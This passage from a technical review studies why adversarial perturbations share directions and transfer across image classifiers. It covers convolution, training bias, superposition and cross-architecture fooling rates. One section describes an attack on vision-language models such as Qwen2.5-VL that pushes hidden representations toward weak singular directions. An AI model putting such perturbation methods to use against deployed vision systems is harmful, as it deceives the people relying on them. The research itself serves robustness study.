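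On CIFAR-10, they kept only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in the training images. In a network trained on these images, the boundary was far away along the removed frequencies. Training an existing network on the filtered images for a few more epochs had the same effect, so a boundary can disappear once the data no longer support it. The network trained only on filtered images lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test images, while the original network classified only 27% of filtered test images correctly. Jetley and colleagues had also filtered images, but without retraining the network. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost in such tests.

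When several directions in the data are informative, a network may use only some of them. In another artificial task, the classes alternated in stripes along one direction, with neighbouring stripes 10 units apart. The classes also differed by a small amount ε along a second direction. Networks relied on the stripes when ε was below 0.2 and on the second direction when it was above 0.5. They classified the test data perfectly in both cases, and changing the random seed made no difference. A boundary between stripes can be 5 units from the data, but the boundary that replaced it at ε = 0.5 was at most about 0.5 units away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to keep each class in one connected region, even if this brings the boundary much closer to the data.

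Perturbing the training images in some directions can also move the boundary in others. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had almost no high-frequency content, but the distance to the boundary increased most in high-frequency directions.

If the shared directions come mainly from the data, networks retrained on the same images should have decision boundaries close to the inputs along the same features, and networks trained on different images should not. But the evidence from photographs concerns whole frequency bands, and two networks could both be sensitive to low frequencies while relying on different patterns within that band.

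### Why convolution favours waves

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2019) traces the shared directions to convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so its output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input. Shifting a sine wave changes only its phase, so if the input is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different strength and phase.

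For example, the one-dimensional filter (¼, ½, ¼) replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. It leaves a constant image unchanged, halves a wave that repeats every four pixels, and removes one that repeats every two. After ten such layers, the four-pixel wave has about a thousandth of its original strength. Stacking layers therefore amplifies small differences in how strongly a filter responds to each wave, and a few frequencies can dominate.

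Tsuzuku and Sato proved that for a stack of linear convolutional layers, the most sensitive input direction is a single wave, possibly with different strengths in different colour channels. This still holds with batch normalisation and skip connections, but layers that reduce the resolution mix a few frequencies. The proof assumes that images wrap around at their edges and that the network has no nonlinear units, so they tested the prediction on real networks.

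They added one wave to every image and recorded how many labels changed. On ImageNet, they used the same wave for all four networks, with each pixel value changing by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. The table compares it with random noise under the same limit, and with the best of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed on other networks:

| Network | Random noise | Single wave | Earlier universal perturbation |
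|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |

A single wave thus had most of the effect of a perturbation found by optimising over 150,528 values. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, hundreds of different waves changed many labels. These waves are perpendicular to one another, so the networks had hundreds of independent directions that worked on most images. Changing a single pixel by the full range had almost no effect.

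The earlier universal perturbations were also concentrated at the low and middle frequencies to which ImageNet networks are sensitive. This may explain why the perturbations look alike even when the cosines between them are small. Two waves of slightly different frequency, for example, are perpendicular but look nearly the same, and a small filter responds to them almost equally.

A fully connected network trained on the same images usually had no such sensitive frequencies, which suggests that the architecture causes them. But fully connected networks tend to classify colour photographs much less accurately, and a network that has learned less from the images may also have fewer directions to exploit.

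The proof explains why the sensitive directions are waves, but not their frequencies, which depend on the filters the network learns from data. Waves also describe photographs well, since the cosine transform comes close to the basis in which the components of natural images are uncorrelated. We would therefore expect wave-shaped perturbations from either the architecture or the data.

### Directions that an architecture learns easily

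To separate the effects of architecture from those of data, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (*Neural Anisotropy Directions*, 2020) built many datasets that differed only in the direction v of the informative feature. Each had 10,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. The two classes differed slightly along v, and there was stronger noise in every perpendicular direction. Rotating v makes the task no harder in principle, and logistic regression solves it easily.

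Deep convolutional networks fitted the training images almost perfectly for every v but classified new images well only for some. Performance on new images depended most strongly on v for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do well on photographs. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions, made performance nearly equal across frequencies.

Pooling has this effect because it makes groups of frequencies indistinguishable. If a layer keeps every fourth value of a signal, four different frequencies produce the same pattern in the output. A class signal at one of them picks up the noise from the other three. The averaging before this step weakens some frequencies more than others, and a signal at a weakened frequency can disappear in the noise. Even when no information is lost, gradient descent learns slowly along the weakened frequencies.

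Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call an architecture's preferred directions, in order of preference, its neural anisotropy directions. They estimate them without any training, from the matrix

E_θ[∇f_θ(x) ∇f_θ(x)ᵀ],

where the average is over random starting weights θ. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the preferred directions. The active-subspace matrix C has the same form but averages over images for one trained network. On the artificial datasets, accuracy fell steadily as v moved down the list of preferred directions.

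Two experiments on CIFAR-10 tested whether the list matters for photographs. In one, the researchers added a faint pattern revealing the class to every training image, using two neighbouring directions on the list. A ResNet-18 could separate the training images by this pattern alone. When the directions were near the top of the list, the network classified ordinary test images very poorly, so it had apparently ignored most of the images' other features. It performed almost normally when the directions were at the bottom. When several features separate the training data, the network seems to use those highest on the list.

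In the other experiment, they reversed the order of the images' components along the list, moving the component along the most preferred direction to the least preferred one. This rotation loses no information. The networks still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy was much lower. Architectures that do well on photographs may therefore be accurate partly because their preferred directions match the useful features.

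Averaging over starting weights removes the effect of any particular draw, so this account predicts that retraining the same architecture gives similar directions. Different architectures should give different directions, because their lists differ. The first directions on ResNet-18's list, for example, combine regularly spaced frequencies, while those for other networks have different patterns. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), Movahedi and colleagues have since proposed the geometric invariance hypothesis, which holds that the directions roughly persist through training.

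The CIFAR-10 experiments measure accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. A direct test would compare the top directions on an architecture's list with the leading singular vectors of the normals to its decision boundary after training. The method so far covers only convolutional networks, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left transformers for later work.

### How gradient training combines features

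Theorems about two-layer networks show how training can produce a universal direction even when the data would allow a far more robust classifier. The networks have the form

N(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

and the sign of N(x) gives the class.

The starting point is an earlier result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training input correctly, its weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of the problem

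minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training input x_i,

where θ contains all the weights and y_i = ±1 is the label. Training thus tends towards small weights that still give every input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. At such a point, each w_j is a weighted sum of training inputs.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that this preference can make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Their example has d training inputs of length √d, each along its own coordinate axis, with half in each class. A network can classify these inputs robustly by giving each input x_j its own hidden unit, with weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1. Because of the bias, the unit outputs zero unless the input is close to x_j. For d = 10,000, no perturbation of length less than 50 changes the label this network gives a training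 input.

Halving the weights and dropping the biases leaves the score on every training input unchanged. But at each training input, all the other units are then exactly at their threshold, so a small perturbation can switch on all 5,000 units of the opposite class. The minimal perturbation has a length of only about 1.4.

The minimal perturbations in this example also share directions. Each input's perturbation slightly reduces that input's own coordinate and raises each of the 5,000 coordinates of the opposite class by the same amount. Perturbations for two inputs of the same class have a cosine of 0.9998, and those for opposite classes are almost perpendicular. Two directions therefore contain nearly all of the perturbations' energy, although the 10,000 training inputs are all perpendicular to one another.

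The theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers any stationary point, for m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular. It states that one vector,

z = η Σ_i y_i x_i,

changes the label of every training input, when subtracted from one class and added to the other. If the classes are balanced, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), whereas some networks that fit the same data resist perturbations of order √d. The direction of z depends only on the training set, and the result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights that reach a low loss. A retrained network should therefore be vulnerable to the same vector.

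The proof applies only when there are few training inputs compared with the dimension, and only to those inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The training set can then be much larger, and the universal vector, now a signed sum of the cluster centres, works on almost all new inputs. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/k). The network generalises well because it responds to all the clusters, but this also makes it fragile, because a perturbation can push slightly along every cluster centre at once and the effects add up.

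These results concern very high-dimensional inputs, and their constants make the assumptions hard to satisfy. ImageNet-size inputs fail the assumptions for any number of clusters when the noise is as long as the cluster centres, and satisfy them for at most eight clusters when the noise is a tenth as long. Real photographs are also far from perpendicular to one another. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of CIFAR-10's variance.

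Experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on the exact assumptions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, in dimensions d up to 1,000. They built the vector from the points with scores close to the lowest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. This one vector changed the labels of all those points at a length well below √d. The required length was almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units.

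Because the labels were random, no feature in these data could help classify new inputs. A universal direction can therefore come from memorised noise. Another random training set would give an almost perpendicular direction, whereas the cluster centres studied by Frei and colleagues stay the same across samples. Retraining can distinguish these cases only if it uses new images from the same source.

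Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied gradient descent on similar clusters, using a network with small starting weights and a fixed output layer. They proved that each hidden unit's weights come to point along an average of cluster centres instead of a single centre. They also proved that if the training labels identify the cluster as well as the class, the network learns the clusters separately and becomes as robust as the data allow. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also improved robustness.

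This is evidence for the role of training, because only the labels change. But detailed labels are not a complete remedy in practice, since networks trained on ImageNet are still vulnerable even though it has 1,000 classes. Each class may combine many features that the labels do not separate.

### Weights that keep their random starting values

Training can also leave a random component in the boundary normals. When all the training data lie in a linear subspace P, as in the setting Melamed and colleagues studied, the component of the first-layer weights perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value.

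They put a lower limit on how much this matters. For a two-layer network with standard starting weights, let ℓ be the number of dimensions outside P, and let k of the m hidden units be active for an input. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

If half the units are active and the data fill 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.48 no matter how long training lasts. In this setting, inputs have length of order √d, or about 55, and the scores of the inputs closest to the boundary stay small. With a gradient of this size, a perturbation much shorter than the input can therefore change the label.

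Unlike the theorems about small weights, this argument predicts that the directions change when the network is retrained from new starting weights. Two independently drawn sets of starting weights are unrelated outside P, so the universal directions they produce should have a cosine of about 0.015 in 2,856 dimensions. A perturbation along one network's direction would then work little better than random noise on the other. Two networks with the same starting weights would share the direction even if their training images differed, as long as both sets of images lay in P.

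Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace, so training does change the weights along the images' low-variance directions, though slowly. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also reduces the random part. At a common learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005, a weight that receives no other gradient shrinks by 0.005% per step. After 78,000 steps, or about 200 passes through CIFAR-10, 2% of it remains.

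Convolutional networks are less likely to have untrained weights, because a first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 inputs, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27. The argument about untrained weights therefore applies most directly to fully connected networks, and perhaps in part to vision transformers, whose first layer often takes patches of several hundred values as input.

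### Features that share dimensions

A layer with m outputs can represent more than m features if the features' directions are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore raise the score of a chosen class by combining many small changes to unrelated features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task where they could control how many classes shared a limited number of dimensions. Each input contained numerical evidence for k classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. A linear network passed the input through a bottleneck of m dimensions, with m smaller than k, before computing the class scores.

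If W is the matrix that maps the input to the bottleneck and w_i is the weight vector of class i, the boundary normal between classes i and j points along

Wᵀ(w_i − w_j).

Every normal is thus a combination of the m rows of W. With 90 classes and a 30-dimensional bottleneck, the normals span at most 30 dimensions, whereas those of an unrestricted linear classifier could span 89. At least in a linear network, a bottleneck shrinks the subspace that the normals share.

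Projected gradient descent found perturbations with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 to those given by this formula. This close agreement is expected in a linear network, because the gradient between two classes is the same everywhere. The result without the bottleneck (m = k) is more informative. In that case, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because every perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed which class had the most evidence.

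In their retraining experiments, Stevinson and colleagues changed only the statistics of the data. They used seven classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck, and compared 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds under each condition. When the input features were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently in the bottleneck, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When features came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. They attribute this to interference avoidance, in which networks arrange features that often occur together so that they don't interfere with one another, and strong correlations leave few ways to do this.

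To study photographs, they placed a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers and trained five networks per setting. For each attack, they compared two lists of numbers, leaving out the original and target classes. One measured how much the perturbation pushed the image towards each class. The other was a prediction of these pushes from the last layer's weights alone. The table shows the average correlation between the two lists:

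| Dataset | m/k = 0.2 | m/k = 0.3 | m/k = 0.5 | m/k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Part of this pattern follows from the geometry. On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.2 means a two-dimensional bottleneck. A change that moves an image from one class to another can take few directions in two dimensions, so it must resemble the predicted change. The low correlation at a ratio of 1 suggests that interference in the last layer explains little about attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Interference may matter more on ImageNet, where ResNet-18 represents 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions.

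The angles between class vectors were similar across seeds, with a correlation between two networks' angles of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and similarly high values on the other datasets. But two networks with the same angles can respond to different pixel patterns, because the layers that map pixels to the bottleneck may differ. The transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come only from the artificial task.

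Stronger weight decay also produced crowding without an added bottleneck. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the number of directions holding 95% of the representation's variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. According to Melamed and colleagues, weight decay makes a network more robust by shrinking its random weights. Both effects could occur in the same network, since the shrinking concerns directions the data don't use, while crowding concerns how tightly the useful features fit together.

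### Weak directions in vision-language models

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) looks for shared directions inside three much larger models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. It analyses the weight matrices of their linear layers. Each right singular vector of a weight matrix is a direction in the layer's input, which the matrix amplifies if the corresponding singular value is large and almost erases if it is near zero.

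The researchers attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with an existing method that makes the hidden representations differ as much as possible from the originals. In two kinds of layers in the models' feed-forward blocks, the attacked representations shifted towards the ten weakest singular vectors, while their share in the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern.

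They then built an attack that pushes representations towards the weak directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, it disrupted the model's descriptions of images more than the best of six other attacks at every perturbation size. On Gemma 3, its advantage was at most 3%. Gemma 3 also had fewer layers with near-zero singular values. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 12% of the layers examined, compared with 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and 28% for LLaVA-1.5. With only three models, the match between the attack's advantage and the share of such layers could be a coincidence.

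A layer's weak directions are the same for every image, so they form a kind of shared subspace. But this subspace lies in the hidden representations and may not have a counterpart among the pixel perturbations, which the researchers computed separately for each photograph.

The shift could also occur simply because clean representations lie mostly along directions that a layer passes on. Almost any large disturbance, even a random one, would then increase the share along the weak directions. Comparing the attacks with equally large random changes to the hidden representations would test this.

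The findings are compatible with those of Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose universal perturbations used the directions that hidden layers amplify most. A perturbation can grow as it passes through the early layers and then end up in directions that a later layer erases. The later layer would lose the information that the perturbation has displaced.

The study did not test transfer to other models, and its method gives little information about the effect of retraining. Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are almost interchangeable, so the individual weak directions could easily differ between two training runs, even if both models had the same number of them.

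### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these sources can operate together. The data provide the features that separate the classes, the architecture makes some of them easier to learn, and training may combine the learned features into a single fragile direction. A narrow layer can then restrict the directions to fewer dimensions, and untrained weights can add a random component.

The sources make different predictions when only one thing changes:

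| Proposed source | New starting weights | New architecture | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that separate the classes | Same directions | Largely the same | Different |
| Convolution and pooling | Same directions | Different | Partly the same |
| Training towards small weights | Same directions | Same for two-layer networks of any width | Different |
| Untrained weights | Different | Different | Same, if the starting weights and unused dimensions are the same |
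| Features sharing dimensions | Same only if the data fix the arrangement | Depends on the width of the narrowest layer | Different |

The shared directions depend on both the data and the architecture. Swapping the frequencies of the training images moved the boundary, and architectures differed in which of several equally informative directions they could learn. The random-label experiments show that the directions need not reflect useful features, though on photographs at least some of them do.

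Changing only the starting weights cannot separate the first three sources in the table, since all three would produce the same directions, but it can show how much of each normal is random. Suppose two networks' normals at an image share a component that makes up a fraction a of each normal's squared length, and the rest is unrelated. The cosine between the normals is then about a. If both networks have a flat boundary at the same distance, a step along one network's normal must be 1/a times the minimal length to cross the other's boundary, or ten times the minimal length if a is one tenth.

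The effect of untrained weights would be easier to identify by comparing two kinds of network pairs. In the first, both networks have the same starting weights but train on different halves of a dataset. In the second, they train on the same images but have different starting weights. If the normals agree more in the first kind of pair, the starting weights matter more than the particular training images. But networks with the same starting weights may also learn similar features, so the comparison should be made separately for the part of each normal within the images' main directions of variation and the part outside them. If untrained weights explain the agreement, sharing starting weights should have a larger effect on the part outside.

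## Whether the subspace recurs across training runs and architectures

If we retrain a network from new random weights, its decision boundary could resemble the old one in three ways. It could have similar statistics, such as the number of adversarial directions per image and their lengths. Perturbations computed on the old network could fool the new one. The normals of both boundaries could also concentrate in the same subspace.

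Evidence that two networks have similar boundary geometry, that perturbations transfer between them, or that they share a subspace does not establish the other two. Suppose network B applies a fixed rotation to its input and then runs network A. On images rotated the opposite way, B has the same distances to the decision boundary and the same singular value spectrum as A, but its normals point in different directions. Perturbations can also transfer without a common subspace, because a long enough step crosses a boundary even at a shallow angle. Two networks could share a 100-dimensional normal subspace and still have perpendicular normals at every image, in which case a minimal perturbation for one would bring the image no closer to the other's boundary.

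### Principal angles and their baselines

Principal angles measure how far two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each further angle is the smallest one available among vectors perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two k-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines c_1, …, c_k of the principal angles. A convenient summary is the mean squared cosine,

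(c_1² + … + c_k²)/k,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It equals the average share of squared length that a random vector from one subspace has in the other.

For example, a horizontal plane in three dimensions and a second plane tilted by 60 degrees meet in a line, so the first principal angle is 0 and the second is 60 degrees. The mean squared cosine is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, which is slightly below the average of 0.667 for two random planes in three dimensions.

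For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d on average, or about 0.0007 for 100 dimensions out of 150,000. Exceeding this baseline would be weak evidence of a specific similarity between two networks, because ImageNet networks are sensitive mainly to low and middle frequencies, and the two could share only that sensitivity. If both subspaces lay at random within the same 3,000 low-frequency dimensions, roughly the number of values in a 32 by 32 colour image, the mean squared cosine would be 0.033, fifty times the baseline. The smallest principal angle would fall from about 87 degrees to 69.

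A fair test also needs an upper reference point, which we can get by estimating one network's subspace twice, from two separate sets of photographs. The overlap between the two estimates will be less than 1, partly because of sampling error and partly because directions with nearly equal singular values can swap order near the cut-off. If that overlap is 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 between two networks means their subspaces are almost as similar as the method can detect.

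The choice of k is arbitrary when the spectrum falls slowly. One way to avoid it is to compare the matrices C = NNᵀ/n of two networks A and B directly:

tr(C_A C_B)/√(tr(C_A²) tr(C_B²)).

The numerator is the average squared cosine between a normal of A and a normal of B, over all pairs of images. If each network spreads its normals evenly over k directions, the ratio equals the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. Otherwise, the ratio gives more weight to the strongest directions.

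Comparing one universal perturbation from each network would be a poor way to test whether the networks share a subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for a single GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine above 0.1, so perturbations from two networks could have a low cosine even if the networks were identical.

### Similar counts and distances

Paiton and colleagues trained five MNIST networks from different random seeds for each training method, normal and adversarial. The number of perpendicular adversarial directions varied only slightly between seeds. For a single image, the perturbation lengths varied less between seeds than between images on one network. Because of this consistency, they used only one seed per network on CIFAR-10. They did not compare the directions themselves across seeds, so the experiment supports only the claim that the number of directions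 and the perturbation lengths are similar across seeds.

Their results also allow a comparison between architectures. For each CIFAR-10 class, they measured the entropy of the wrong classes that the adversarial directions lead to, which is higher when the directions are spread more evenly across those classes. The entropies have a correlation of about 0.8 between the normally trained ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, but only about 0.3 between the adversarially trained pair. On both normally trained networks, for example, the directions around frogs lead to relatively few classes. Both correlations are imprecise because there are only ten classes. Two networks can also place the same classes near an image while using different pixel patterns to separate them.

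### One perturbation on six architectures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and tested it on the other five. Each pixel value changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. The rows of the table give the network used to compute the perturbation, and the columns give the network tested:

| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
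|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The rates on other networks range from 39.2% to 74.0% and average 52%. The highest are between similar architectures, namely VGG-16 with VGG-19 and VGG-F with CaffeNet. Tsuzuku and Sato measured rates of 8% to 12% for random noise under the same pixel limit, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the transfer.

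It is less clear that this transfer requires a common subspace. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave pattern to every image and changed 49.7% of VGG-16's labels, more than perturbations computed on VGG-F, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 did. Much of the transfer to VGG-16 could therefore come from a general sensitivity to certain frequencies. On GoogLeNet, the wave changed 34.6% of labels, while the transferred perturbations changed 48% to 57%, so GoogLeNet and the source networks seem to share more than this sensitivity.

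The rates also depend on which network is the source. The VGG-16 perturbation changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but the GoogLeNet perturbation changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's. Overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference alone. Other influences include how far each network's boundary is from the images and how the algorithm chose a vector within the subspace.

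### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks on the same 100 photographs, which all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.03 to 0.04 among three ResNets of different depths, and 0.01 to 0.02 for pairs that included VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The paper describes the gradients as orthogonal to each other, yet many perturbations transferred.

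In a space with so many dimensions, it matters a great deal whether two networks' gradients are exactly perpendicular or only nearly so. The length of the step needed to cross a flat boundary is inversely proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the boundary's normal. At a cosine of 0.1, a perturbation from one network must be ten times as long as the other network's own minimal perturbation, and at 0.02 it must be 50 times as long. A random direction would need a step nearly 390 times as long.

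Their experiments varied the size of the perturbation. The table gives the average error rate on networks other than the one attacked. For random noise, it is the average over all five networks:

| Change to each image | Root-mean-square change per pixel value | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised perturbation, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 8% |
| Random noise | 4.9 | 2% |
| Optimised perturbation, large | 22.5 to 23.8 | 80% |
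| Single step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 82% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 23% |

A rough calculation that assumes flat boundaries gives the same pattern. The gradient step is about 9,100 units long, or about 18% of the length of an average photograph. At a cosine of 0.02, it moves a photograph about 180 units along the other network's gradient, well beyond the typical distance of 50 units to the boundary. A small optimised perturbation is about 500 units long and moves the photograph about 10 units if its cosine is similar. Random noise as long as the gradient step typically moves it about 24 units, in either direction. So a slight alignment between the networks' gradients is enough to explain why large perturbations transfer.

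This also complicates the distinction between useful features and bugs of a single network. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, the share of perturbations that counted as bugs fell from about half to almost none as the pixel limit rose. Part of this drop could be geometric, since a perturbation too short to affect other networks may cross their boundaries when the attacker extends it in the same direction.

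The low cosines do not rule out a common subspace. Liu and colleagues averaged signed cosines, so positive and negative values could cancel. If two networks' normals were unrelated vectors in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the cosine at each photograph would typically be about 0.08 in size, but the average would be close to zero. Squaring the cosines before averaging would avoid this. The reported averages still show that two networks' normals partly align at the same photograph. If the normals were unrelated directions in the whole input space, an average over 100 photographs would be within about 0.0005 of zero, and all ten pairs of networks were far above that.

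Networks fooled by the same transferred perturbation often assigned different wrong labels. When a photograph was perturbed by a gradient step computed on VGG-16, two networks that both misclassified it gave it the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. When Liu and colleagues aimed perturbations at a chosen class, another network assigned that class to at most 5% of the photographs. A perturbation can therefore fool two networks by moving an image across the boundary with a different class in each, which the fooling rate does not show.

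Attacking several networks at once worked much better. Perturbations computed on four networks together, at a root-mean-square change of about 17, left the fifth network right on at most 6% of photographs. When they aimed at a chosen class, the fifth network assigned that class to 11% to 46% of the photographs. If each network's normal has a fraction a of its squared length in a shared component and the rest is unrelated, the average of n networks' normals has a cosine with a new network's normal of

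a/√(a + (1 − a)/n).

For a = 0.02, this is 0.02 with one network and 0.04 with four, and it approaches √a ≈ 0.14 as more networks are added. It rises because averaging cancels the parts specific to each network and keeps the shared part.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the boundaries of all five networks in the same plane, spanned by a random direction and VGG-16's gradient at one photograph of an anemone fish. The regions in which the networks recognised the fish had similar outlines, but VGG-16's region contained a small hole that the others lacked, so a perturbation ending there would fool only VGG-16. This illustrates how a network can have adversarial examples of its own even when its boundary resembles those of other networks, though a plane through one photograph is little evidence of how common such holes are.

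### Transferable directions and the distance between boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether perpendicular adversarial directions found on one MNIST network also fool a second. On average, 24.87 of 44.28 directions transferred between two fully connected networks of different depths, and 2.24 of 15.18 transferred between two convolutional networks. Paiton and colleagues later pointed out that clipping had made the directions no longer exactly perpendicular.

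Even without clipping, 25 transferable directions would not imply that the two networks share a 25-dimensional normal subspace. Steps in 25 mutually perpendicular directions can all reach a single flat boundary, so the directions could transfer even if the networks shared only that boundary's normal.

Random combinations of the directions transferred better than the separate directions. They fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. A likely reason is that combinations lie closer to the gradient. With 15 perpendicular directions placed evenly around the gradient, each has a cosine of only 0.26 with it, while a random combination with positive weights has a cosine of roughly 0.8. The 63% rate is also close to the 68% transfer rate of a step along the gradient. The 99% rate suggests that the weights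 were positive, because if they could be negative, about half of the combinations would point away from a flat boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two networks' boundaries are when approached from the same digit. Along an adversarial direction for the first fully connected network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the digit, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. For most pairs of models among logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, the gap between the two boundaries was also smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. This held along random directions and directions towards a digit of another class too.

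These distances suggest that the two fully connected networks have well-aligned normals. The second network's boundary is at most about 1.96 units away along the first network's adversarial direction. If that boundary is flat and its nearest point is also 1.64 units away, the cosine between the direction and the boundary's normal is at least 1.64/1.96 = 0.84. If the nearest point is only half that far, the cosine is at least 0.42, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. The estimate is rough because the distances are averages over many digits. It is still far above the 0.01 to 0.04 for gradients on ImageNet, so agreement between networks on MNIST is a poor guide to agreement on photographs.

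Adversarially training the second network increased the gap between the boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. A transferred perturbation then needed a total length of about 2.3, still below the limit of 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this defence had barely moved the boundary. Their conclusion may not hold for newer forms of adversarial training, which moved the boundary much farther away in the CIFAR-10 networks of Paiton and colleagues.

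### When a common direction must exist

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that some common directions follow from the training data alone. Consider all the linear classifiers that label a two-class training set correctly, each written with a weight vector w of length 1 and an offset b. One of them has the largest margin γ*, meaning that its boundary is as far as possible from the closest training input. Its weight vector has the form

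w* = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i y_i = 0,

where the x_i are the training inputs and y_i = ±1 are their labels. For any other classifier in the set, with margin γ,

w·w* = Σ_i α_i y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ γ Σ_i α_i > 0.

The inequality holds because a correct classifier has y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ γ at every training input. A long enough step along w*, with its sign set by the input's class, therefore changes every such classifier's label for every training input.

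Applying the same calculation to w* itself shows that Σ_i α_i = 1/γ*, so the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. A classifier with a tenth of the largest possible margin therefore has a cosine of at least 0.1 with w*. Two such classifiers can have perpendicular normals and still both be vulnerable along w*. So even in the simplest case, models with nearly perpendicular gradients can share an adversarial direction.

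Charles and colleagues extended this to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples. They proved that if each classifier labels most of its own sample correctly and with some confidence, then with high probability a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on a large share of both training sets. The theorem does not limit the length of the step along that direction, so the step could be much longer than the minimal perturbation.

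They also cover two-layer networks of rectified linear units whose output weights are all non-negative. For these networks, the region with the negative label is convex. Let v point from a training input of the negative class to one of the positive class. Because the region is convex, if one input in it could move along v forever without leaving, every input in it could. But the negative training input reaches the positive one by moving along v, so v must eventually take every input out of the region. The step may have to be very long, though, and v is only the difference between two images. Ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, so the argument does not apply to them.

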